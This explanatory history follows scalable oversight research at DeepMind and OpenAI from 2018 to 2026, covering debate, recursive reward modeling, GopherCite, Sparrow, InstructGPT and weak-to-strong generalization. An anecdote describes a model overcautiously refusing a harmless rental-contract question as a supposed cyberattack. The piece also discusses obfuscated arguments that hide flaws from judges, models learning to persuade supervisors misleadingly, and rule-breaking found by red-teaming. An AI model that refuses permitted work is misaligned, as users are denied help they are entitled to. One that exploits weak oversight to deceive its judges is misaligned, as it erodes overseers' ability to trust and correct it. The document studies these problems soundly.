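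The difficulty also undercuts the 2018 theorem, which the group had extended from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano argued that once the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power, people can trust debate only for problems in a much smaller class, MA. Those are roughly the problems where one side can write out a complete proof and the judge can check it with the help of some random choices, so the back-and-forth of a debate adds little to what a judge could do with a written proof.

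A reader of the post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate over whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The researchers agreed this was the natural next step. But they worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from having done a lot of physics problems and sensing that one approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. They also said they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Better debaters might have found some of them, but AI systems might equally be better than people at hiding them.

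### Why the problem isn't only about debate

Barnes and Christiano expected amplification to have the same weakness. If a question is split into parts that the AI system can't really answer, the combined answer may be wrong, and nobody can tell a bad split from a good one without going through the entire tree of questions.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that any scalable oversight method could run into the problem once the tasks are beyond what people can reliably supervise. He named constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge outputs against written principles, as another example. His reasoning also applies to a single model. A very capable model still has limits, and it may be much better at producing evidence for a claim than evidence against it, even when the evidence against it should decide the matter. If training rewards the model for convincing the supervisor,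 it will learn to make claims of that kind. He thought this was likely but not certain. The argument seems right to me for recursive reward modeling too. An assistant that reports on one function at a time would pass 1,023 of them correctly, and the engineer would learn very little from that.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be beyond what real debaters can compute, and Barnes and Christiano didn't claim to have discovered this weakness. Their new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that a judge had no good way to spot them. Irving said in 2026 that he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years before.

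The debate experiments Irving had argued for continued at OpenAI after he left, under the person he had hired to run them, and they revealed the main known obstacle to debate. Irving had taken part in the 2019 experiments himself, and a year later Barnes and Christiano thanked him for comments on their drafts. The research does not seem to have depended on his working at OpenAI.

The debate work may have depended more on Christiano and Barnes, who stayed at OpenAI, than on Irving. In December 2020 they thought the next steps were theory or machine-learning experiments rather than more debates between people. Christiano left the following month, and Barnes left some time after April 2021. The problem was still unsolved, and Irving was working for the British government by the time he and others proposed a protocol to avoid it.

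## 2019 to 2023: Irving's team at DeepMind

DeepMind was building large language models that might become good enough to debate, and Irving spent most of the next four years working on those models rather than on debates between them. Some of this was capabilities work. For example, he was one of many co-authors on a 2022 DeepMind paper about language models that look up passages in a vast database of text.

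Irving's own team became known for GopherCite and Sparrow, systems that answered questions for one person at a time. Neither system argued against an opponent, but the researchers described both as groundwork for debate.

### Two alignment teams

By May 2022 DeepMind had two alignment groups within a larger unit called Technical AGI Safety. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, and the other was the Alignment Team. In *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) wrote that, very roughly, the Alignment Team came up with approaches and Irving's team made them work at scale.

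The Alignment Team was concerned with AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. Its members ran many small projects, such as building tools to look inside language models and estimating how likely various alignment plans were to succeed. They often judged ideas by argument alone, which was fast but gave them less feedback from reality. Irving's team had fewer, larger projects and used the strongest models available. Its goal was for capable systems to do what people want even when people have trouble knowing what that is. This included removing factual errors, subtle biases and deception that a human reviewer would normally miss. The team was therefore working on scalable oversight under a slightly different name.

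The division wasn't strict. One of the Alignment Team's projects was to test process-based feedback, in which people judge a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Later that year Irving co-wrote a DeepMind paper comparing this with feedback on the final answer alone, using maths word problems.

The first part of his team's plan was to help people oversee a system by having it explain what it does, cite evidence and argue against itself when it is wrong. The team also wanted the explanations to match the system's real reasoning, and planned to attack its own models to find failures that don't appear in normal use. Shah and Irving argued that none of these methods would be enough alone. A system could make a decision first and invent a respectable reason afterwards. A complete and honest account of its reasoning might be far too long to read. People who attack a model also need a way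 to tell when they have found a failure.

Debate was their example of how to help the supervisor, though they now interpreted it more loosely than Irving had in 2018. They wrote that the correct interpretation of debate was "agents should critique themselves", and they expected the final method to differ from a pure debate in many ways. With a definition that broad, almost any work on explaining answers counts as progress towards debate, so any claim of progress has to be judged by what each system contributed.

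The team also advertised for cognitive scientists, who could run the kind of experiments Irving and Askell had urged in 2019, with human participants and no machine learning. An advertisement for another post on the team, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, lists debate, human feedback, citing evidence and using language models to attack other language models among the team's techniques.

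### GopherCite and the verbatim quote

A language model can make up answers to factual questions that are as convincing as correct ones, so the person asking has to look up the answer to check it. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to quote evidence for its answers. They started with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In one example, the resulting system, GopherCite, answers that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane and quotes a sentence about the cartoon that mentions "their talking Great Dane".

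It produces an answer in four steps:

1. It sends the question to Google Search and collects the top documents.
2. It reads the documents one at a time and drafts many answers, up to 64 in the experiments. Each answer comes with a quote from the document.
3. A reward model scores the drafts, and GopherCite gives the one with the highest score.
4. If even the best score falls below a set threshold, GopherCite can say "I don't know".

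When the model writes a quote, the software allows only text that appears in the document, so the model can't invent or alter the words.

The reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons. Raters saw a question with two answers and said whether each answer was plausible, whether its quote supported it, and which answer they preferred. They were supposed to mark an answer as supported only if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model was given the same short quote as the rater, not the full document, so it could not reward an answer for evidence the rater never saw.

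On 115 short factual questions, raters judged the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported by their evidence 80% of the time. Answers and evidence that people picked from Wikipedia scored 83.5%, a difference well within the margin of error for so few questions. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, GopherCite scored 67%. When it declined the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the Reddit ones.

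On the short questions, the model's first draft passed 50% of the time, while the best of 64 drafts, as chosen by the reward model, passed 80% of the time. The reward model was therefore useful for picking good answers as well as for training, although producing the extra drafts took far more computing.

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, and found no improvement in truthfulness. A quote can come from a novel or an unreliable website, so it doesn't prove that the answer is true. It also doesn't show why the model gave that answer, because the model writes the answer before the quote.

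Menick and colleagues meant quoting to be a component that developers could build into dialogue or debate. Debaters in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits couldn't invent evidence, and verbatim quotes partly extend that restriction to arguments in words. A dishonest debater can still take a sentence out of context, but an honest opponent can quote the next sentence. The researchers suggested that debate might therefore discourage the model from choosing misleading quotes. GopherCite had no opponent, and its raters saw only the passage it selected.

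### Sparrow and its 23 rules

Six months later, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) moved from single questions to conversations. Its system, Sparrow, used a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow itself determined whether to search the web and show a quote. Eight of GopherCite's eleven authors also worked on Sparrow, and Irving supervised the project with Lisa Anne Hendricks and Nat McAleese.

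The researchers broke good behaviour down into 23 written rules for Sparrow, including bans on making threats, giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings. They then collected two kinds of human judgement. In one task, raters read part of a conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, a rater received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and reported whether it did.

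Asking raters about specific rules gave better data than asking about harm in general. When pairs of raters judged the same conversations, their agreement on whether the model had broken any specific rule was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on whether the model had been harmful in general was 0.37. Raters trying to make the model break a specific rule also found failures that others seldom thought to look for, such as the model giving financial advice.

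From these judgements the researchers trained one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, and another to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule. Before each reply, Sparrow drafted eight candidates, four with evidence from the web and four without. It chose the one with the highest combined score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{\bar{R}}} \times \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

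R is the preference score for the reply and R̄ is the average preference score, so the first part is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. This part has the same form as the formula in the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and their colleagues. Each p is the predicted chance that Sparrow is following one of the n rules, and the second part is the geometric mean of these chances.

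Averaging keeps the penalty for breaking one rule fairly small. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply is certain to follow 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of following the other. If it has a 90% chance of beating an average reply, it scores about 0.74. A reply that is certain to follow every rule but has only a 70% chance of beating an average reply scores 0.70, so Sparrow would choose the first reply, which almost certainly breaks a rule.

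Sparrow also learned from both scores through reinforcement learning. During training it wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in many conversations, and each reply could start a new exchange. This resembled the self-play in the 2018 debate proposal, except that the two roles were not opponents and the simulated user got no reward for exposing a mistake.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers checked a small set of ordinary conversations themselves and judged Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true around 80% of the time, but they warned that anyone looking for mistakes could easily find some.

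Sparrow's results varied widely across the rules behind the 8% average. Training did not make it less likely to produce stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that web searches often turned up convincing support for bad answers on some of these subjects. They had also collected less data on rules about more upsetting content, to protect the raters. Many of the people who picked the best replies had never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have rewarded rule-breaking without knowing it.

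### From chatting to supervising

The researchers chose dialogue partly because they expected people to need it to supervise AI systems. They illustrated this with their own disagreement over one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone kind and caring like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, because the user had asked for a boyfriend and never mentioned their own gender. The first researcher agreed, and then a third noticed that Sparrow hadn't made clear that it had no gender.

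Several experts needed several messages to judge one short reply, and a paid rater working alone could easily have missed either point. Glaese and colleagues thought that a capable enough AI system could supply such corrections. If two systems did so as opponents, the result would be debate. Glaese and colleagues also wanted people and systems to work together to clarify what each side meant. Irving had drawn much the same lesson from an early human debate in which the judge misunderstood a question.

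The evidence that this would work was mixed, as they acknowledged. Saunders, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI had found that model-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries. But in a different experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that seeing explanations did not make people more accurate.

Sparrow gave Irving's team experience with conversations and a working system for collecting human judgements about them. It did not test whether honesty wins an argument, because it did not include debates. Glaese and colleagues said they had worked on "width", meaning a wide range of rules and topics, and had left "depth", which included debate, for later.

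### The racist poems

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 about an experiment from the Sparrow project. The team had a version that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements and had learned mostly by answering factual questions. They then trained it on some poems so that it could write poetry as well. Its factual answers were still free of racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poetry.

Irving concluded that good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to a very different kind. When it doesn't, developers have to change the data or the training method. He gave the story as one reason he trusts generalization less than many people at AI companies do. This doubt went back to his disagreement with Amodei at OpenAI.

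Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely apply a rule against racism to poetry. Irving accepted that generalization may improve as models do, but he didn't want anyone to rely so heavily on that. He mentioned that Claude Fable, a recent Anthropic model, had refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it took the request for something like a cyberattack.

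The rental contract shows that newer models still apply rules in the wrong places, though refusing a harmless request is very different from writing a racist poem. The poem story is also a memory from about four years earlier and has no figures, but the Sparrow paper has some on a related problem. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but reinforcement learning made it rely on stereotypes more in some tests. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer them, its bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no overall lean and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying less often that it didn't know.

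Anyone who reads a racist poem can see what's wrong with it, so the team could have collected more data and retrained the model. The harder case for Irving's argument is a task where people can't recognise the bad output. The Sparrow results can't show how often good behaviour would carry over to such tasks, but they show that developers shouldn't assume it will.

### Recursive reward modeling after Leike

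Irving and Leike overlapped at DeepMind until Leike left for OpenAI in 2021. GopherCite and Sparrow, which came out in 2022, both use reward models, but not recursively. In GopherCite, the model that writes an answer also gives the rater a supporting quote. The quote makes the answer easier to judge, as an assistant's report would in Leike's proposal, but GopherCite doesn't train a separate assistant or use the trained model to help raters train another.

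DeepMind researchers continued to refer to recursive reward modeling. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) cites it, and Glaese and colleagues listed it with debate and amplification as earlier work on using AI systems to help human supervisors. In 2023 Irving and two colleagues mentioned it as an alternative to debate. Shah and Irving's recruitment post, however, uses debate as its example and doesn't mention recursive reward modeling.

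In these papers, the researchers cite recursive reward modeling but don't try it. This is only weak evidence that a proposal follows its author to a new employer. Most of the papers came from Irving's own team, which had good reason to prefer debate, and companies don't publish everything they try. Legg, who had co-written the proposal, was also still at DeepMind, so the company had not lost everyone who understood the method.

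### A debate that the honest side can afford

In November 2023, a month before he left DeepMind, Irving returned to the theory of debate with colleagues Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. The 2018 theorem relied on debaters with unlimited computing power. Even an honest debater might need a number of steps that doubles every time the problem gets slightly bigger. In the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the honest debater needs to do only somewhat more work than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and writes a plan for reviewing the studies. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and records every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she estimates how people would judge it, for instance a 75% chance that a rater would call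 a particular study flawed. The other debater, Bob, checks her work and can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong. Raters then judge that step without having to read the rest of the review, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them call the study flawed.

This works only if a person with enough time could check the whole argument by reading it. Bob also has to recognise a bad step when he sees one, so obfuscated arguments are still a problem when he can't. Both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the proof does not cover raters who are consistently wrong about some kinds of question. Small errors must not build up either, which is measured by a number K. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can shift the chance of a given final answer by at most two points, K is 2. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the saving disappears once K approaches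 the square root of the number of steps. When K is small, the number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, raters would still have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. Theorists seldom try to keep such constants small, so this is not a forecast of how many judgements a practical version would need, but it shows how far the theorem was from a usable training method.

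### Glaese's move to OpenAI

Mia Glaese co-wrote the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. She was one of Sparrow's technical leads and helped build most of its main parts, including the reward model for the rules and the software for collecting human judgements. She later went to OpenAI, and by February 2026 she was a vice-president of research there, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She was then speaking for the company about its support for a research fund run by AISI.

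Glaese is the clearest case of a Sparrow or GopherCite author moving to OpenAI. She probably brought useful experience, since Buteau's profile describes her as leading OpenAI's teams on model alignment and human data, which is close to what she did on Sparrow. But OpenAI already knew the basic methods. Its researchers had helped to invent RLHF, and in 2021 they had released WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with quotes from web pages. Menick and colleagues were still developing GopherCite when WebGPT came out, and described the two as closely related. The companies had therefore built very similar systems within months of each other before Glaese moved.

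## 2021 to May 2024: Leike at OpenAI

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, as several of its best-known safety researchers were leaving. Amodei and others had left to found Anthropic, and Christiano left in January to start ARC. Askell, Irving's co-author on the paper about social scientists, was at Anthropic by early 2022.

Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). When he moved to OpenAI, he posted on X that he loved the company's work on reward modeling, especially its use of human preferences to align GPT-3, and looked forward to building on it (quoted in VentureBeat, 2024). The post explains what attracted him to OpenAI, but it is poor evidence of why he left DeepMind, because people starting a new job seldom announce what they disliked about the old one. The departures had also left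 OpenAI short of senior alignment researchers, which may have made the job more attractive, though this is speculation.

OpenAI was using reward modeling on a large language model before Leike arrived, so his move can't explain why the company adopted the method. He may still have brought the idea of applying it recursively.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train it to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Leike and Ryan Lowe led the team. Ouyang had previously worked with Barnes on the physics debates.

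The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used some 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model from the first step to earn high scores from the reward model. They subtracted a penalty when its responses drifted too far from what it would have written before.

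Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs to learn from. For each pair, the reward model's training tries to make this number small:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\left(\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}\right)$$

r_w is the score of the response the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score of the other. The fraction is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response, as in the 2017 paper. If the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is about 1.31. The penalty in the third step guards against the kind of exploitation seen in the 2018 Atari experiments.

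The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 also got a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

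These figures mostly measure what the contractors liked, and the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. But a separate group who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned its trainers' tastes.

It still made silly mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories from unnamed experts, then wrote that none had hard evidence behind it. "It will still sometimes ignore an instruction or say something toxic," Leike told Fortune (2022). It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

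InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs, a more encouraging result than Irving's story about the racist poems. Over 96% of its training data was in English, and very little of it involved code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this ability with selected examples and did not measure how often it appeared. They took it as a sign that a model can learn the general idea of following instructions from a narrow set of examples. Leike's team later made this kind of generalization its main subject.

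InstructGPT was trained with plain reward modeling, since the contractors judged its responses without help from another model. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block for recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification. They acknowledged that they had not faced the problems that arise only when a system is better than the people judging it.

### Summarising books that the rater hasn't read

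OpenAI had already tried a version of the recursion. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team. Christiano left in January 2021, so the project had presumably started by about the time Leike arrived.

The researchers estimated that having raters read every novel in full would cost over 50 times as much per example, so they split up the job. Software cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one. The software then joins neighbouring summaries for the model to summarise again, until one summary covers the whole book. If each round makes the text ten times shorter, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

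At each level, raters read only the text that the model had to summarise, which might be a dozen short summaries. They either wrote their own summary or picked the better of two summaries by the model. The model learned from both kinds of data, first by imitation and then through RLHF.

The researchers tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores, but the model's were clearly worse on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

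Wu and colleagues said their method counts as recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help people judge the higher ones. That seems fair, because the model learned from feedback that people couldn't have given as easily without its help. But Wu and colleagues also called the method a form of amplification, which was Christiano's idea, so the project is weak evidence that Leike brought the recursion to OpenAI.

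It was also an easy case in one respect, because fixed rules divided the book and neither people nor models had to work out how to break up a difficult judgment. Training on all the levels gave no clear benefit over training on only the opening passages and the first summary made from them, though the model could apply what it learned from those to the higher levels.

The method had some of the weaknesses that Leike and his co-authors had worried about in 2018. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A rater working from the summary could not have noticed the mistake, because raters were told to judge each new summary against the text in front of them, not against the book. Mistakes like this built up from level to level. Small hints of growing love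 or resentment could also disappear, because no single hint was important enough to include in its chapter's summary.

### Models that criticise summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about a passage and to point out flaws in the answers, to help human raters judge them. In one example, the passage is a story about a quiet king called Steve who does all the work himself. The model says the setting is a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it is the video game Minecraft.

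In the main experiment, raters tried to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

The planted flaws allowed a better test, because the person who wrote each misleading summary knew what was wrong with it. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, each with a margin of about five points. The help didn't seem to make them accept many more bad criticisms. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters.

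Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, and many were things the summary had left out. Saunders and colleagues also admitted that the task wasn't very hard, since people could do it unaided in about ten minutes. The experiment therefore can't show how much critiques would help the engineer with the twenty-thousand-line program.

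They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was poor with how well it could explain the problem. The model produced two answers, and they tested two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model chose the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. On summaries, the first method chose better answers, and larger models didn't close the gap. On two of the four artificial tasks, the second method did better.

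Barnes had run into the same problem in the physics debates. A critic that can't put its suspicions into words doesn't help a rater much. Saunders had worked with Barnes and Christiano on obfuscated arguments, and he and his co-authors listed this problem as a limitation of their whole approach.

Saunders and colleagues completed only half a step of the recursion with their critiques. They trained an assistant and showed that it helped people judge summaries, but they didn't use the assisted judgments to train a better summariser. They proposed doing that next, followed by critics of critics. The work also resembles debate, except that one side makes objections and nobody answers them. The models learned only by imitating people, so they weren't rewarded for winning arguments.

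Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, that the result had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because helping people evaluate was easier than he had expected.

### The plan in 2022

In August 2022 OpenAI published its alignment strategy, *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike, Schulman and Wu, 2022). The authors didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, and named recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification as ways to help people judge harder work. OpenAI's "main direction" at the time was based on recursive reward modeling.

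Their ultimate goal was to build an AI system that was aligned well enough to trust and could help solve the remaining alignment problems. People would do less of the research themselves and spend more time reviewing the system's work, with help from recursive reward modeling.

Three months earlier, Irving's recruitment post at DeepMind had used debate as its example and left out recursive reward modeling. In effect, the two proposals had switched companies along with their authors. This swap is better evidence that the moves had influence than any single project is, although OpenAI had other reasons to be less interested in debate. Its own researchers had discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, and most of the people who knew debate best had left.

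The 2018 reward modeling paper assumed that judging work is easier than producing it, and the plan extended this assumption to alignment research. Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he thought the assumption held for alignment research too. Saunders and colleagues, including Leike, had described a task where it may fail. To judge a plan for solving climate change, people may need answers to difficult economic questions, and to judge those answers they may need predictions about the effects of climate change.

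Leike replied to this kind of worry that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they are in trouble even when a human writes it. That is a good point, but the two cases aren't equal, because training an AI system on reviewers' approval gives it far more chances to learn what they overlook than a human researcher gets.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence, its term for AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. They still planned to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to do much of the work, and they now aimed to make it roughly as capable as a human researcher.

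OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". News reports often shortened this to 20% of its computing power, which could mean a lot more. If the company had 100 units of computing in July 2023 and bought another 300 over the next few years, the promise would cover 20 units, or 5% of the new total. It was still a large commitment, and Wiblin believed it made this the best-resourced effort of its kind so far.

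### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's best-known research, examined what happens if the supervisor stays weak, whereas debate and recursive reward modeling try to make the supervisor better. A strong model may already know how to tell safe code from dangerous code, so a supervisor that mislabels many examples might still be good enough to show the model that this is the task.

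They couldn't test this on superhuman models, so they used a small model as the supervisor and a large one as the student. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers and treated its performance as the ceiling.

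Their main measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose a small model correctly sorts 60% of programs into safe and dangerous, and a large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If the large model is instead trained on the small model's labels and gets 75%, it has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 50%. At 84%, its PGR would be 80%. A PGR of zero means the large model does no better than the small one.

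The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The "GPT-2-level" supervisors were small members of that family, with roughly the ability of GPT-2, and not GPT-2 itself. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or using common sense | About 50% with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student; about 25% with the smallest supervisor | A confidence term raised it to nearly 80% |
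| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. Without it, the student learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy those mistakes. With the term, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on the language tasks, despite having a much weaker supervisor. The term helped little, or made results worse, when the two models were close in size.

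For chess, the researchers used the small model to train a slightly larger one, then used that model to train a larger one still, and so on up to the strongest. Leike had hoped to align increasingly capable systems in much the same way. The method worked for chess, but it made little difference on the language tasks in early trials and none when predicting preferences.

The poor result on preferences matters most for Leike's earlier work, because the reward model in RLHF has to predict human preferences. If a future system surpasses people as GPT-4 surpassed the small model, a reward model trained on human judgments may capture little of the system's ability to recognize good answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They hadn't used their reward models to train other models, so they didn't know whether even the better ones would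 stay accurate once a system was trained to earn high scores from them.

They also said their results might be too optimistic. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text in which people answer questions like the ones in the tests, so the right answers were probably familiar. A superhuman system couldn't be trained on superhuman answers from the internet, because there are none. An experiment with images made this less worrying, because a newer model that had never seen any labels still did much better than the old image classifier that taught it.

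The other difference is how easily the model can imitate its supervisor. Language models learn from human writing, so they are very good at predicting what a person would say, but GPT-4 had no similar training in predicting a small model's answers. A future system might therefore copy its human supervisors' mistakes much more easily, and training would reward it for doing so. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also found that too much training on weak labels is a danger, and that the supervisor needs to be fairly accurate and able to estimate well how likely it is to be wrong.

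PGR is also limited in practice because calculating it requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for the tasks the team was ultimately worried about. The engineer could train a model on her own doubtful judgments of code and hope it had learned to do better, but she would need another way to find out whether it had.

Burns and colleagues described this work as a complement to scalable oversight. A team could use both by improving the supervisor first and then relying on the student to go further. But the work was a noticeable change from the 2022 plan, and Leike hadn't changed employers in between.

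### The May 2024 resignations

In November 2023, a few weeks before the weak-to-strong paper came out, Sutskever and other OpenAI board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever apologised and largely disappeared from public view. Several safety researchers then left. Saunders left early in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost confidence in the company, resigned in April. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*).

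Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned." Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, but three days later Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its main priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

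OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's request for comment when Hetzner reported the departures on 15 May. Carroll Wainwright, a colleague who had worked on InstructGPT, wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe. Wainwright's statement supports Leike's account of his own priorities, but it doesn't show whether Leike was right about OpenAI's priorities.

On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. The team had lasted about ten months of its planned four years. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

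## 2024 to 2026: oversight research at the companies after the moves

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, and Leike left OpenAI five months later. Their departures help show whether each company had worked on debate or recursive reward modeling mainly because one of them was there. DeepMind's work on debate continued without Irving, and seven months after he left, his former colleagues published a large test of debate between language models.

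### DeepMind tests debate without Irving

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined whether a weak model judges more accurately after strong models have argued in front of it. The group included Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked with Irving on the 2023 debate theory, and Rohin Shah, who had written the 2022 recruitment post with him. Every question had two possible answers, and the judge chose between them under one of three conditions:

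- **Direct answering:** the judge had no help.
- **Consultancy:** one strong model argued for an answer and the judge could question it. The researchers gave it the wrong answer to defend half the time.
- **Debate:** two copies of the strong model argued for opposite answers, usually over three rounds.

The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and software checked their quotes against it, using a method similar to GopherCite's. Five sets covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set used images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models served as judges in separate runs.

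Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. The comparison with direct answering was less flattering:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
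| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Because the researchers made so many comparisons, GPT-3.5's improvement in the last column, with a p-value of 0.037, could easily be luck. When there was a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

The judges in the last column are closer to the position of the engineer with the twenty-thousand-line program, who has access to the code but lacks time and skill. Debate gave these judges little or no help.

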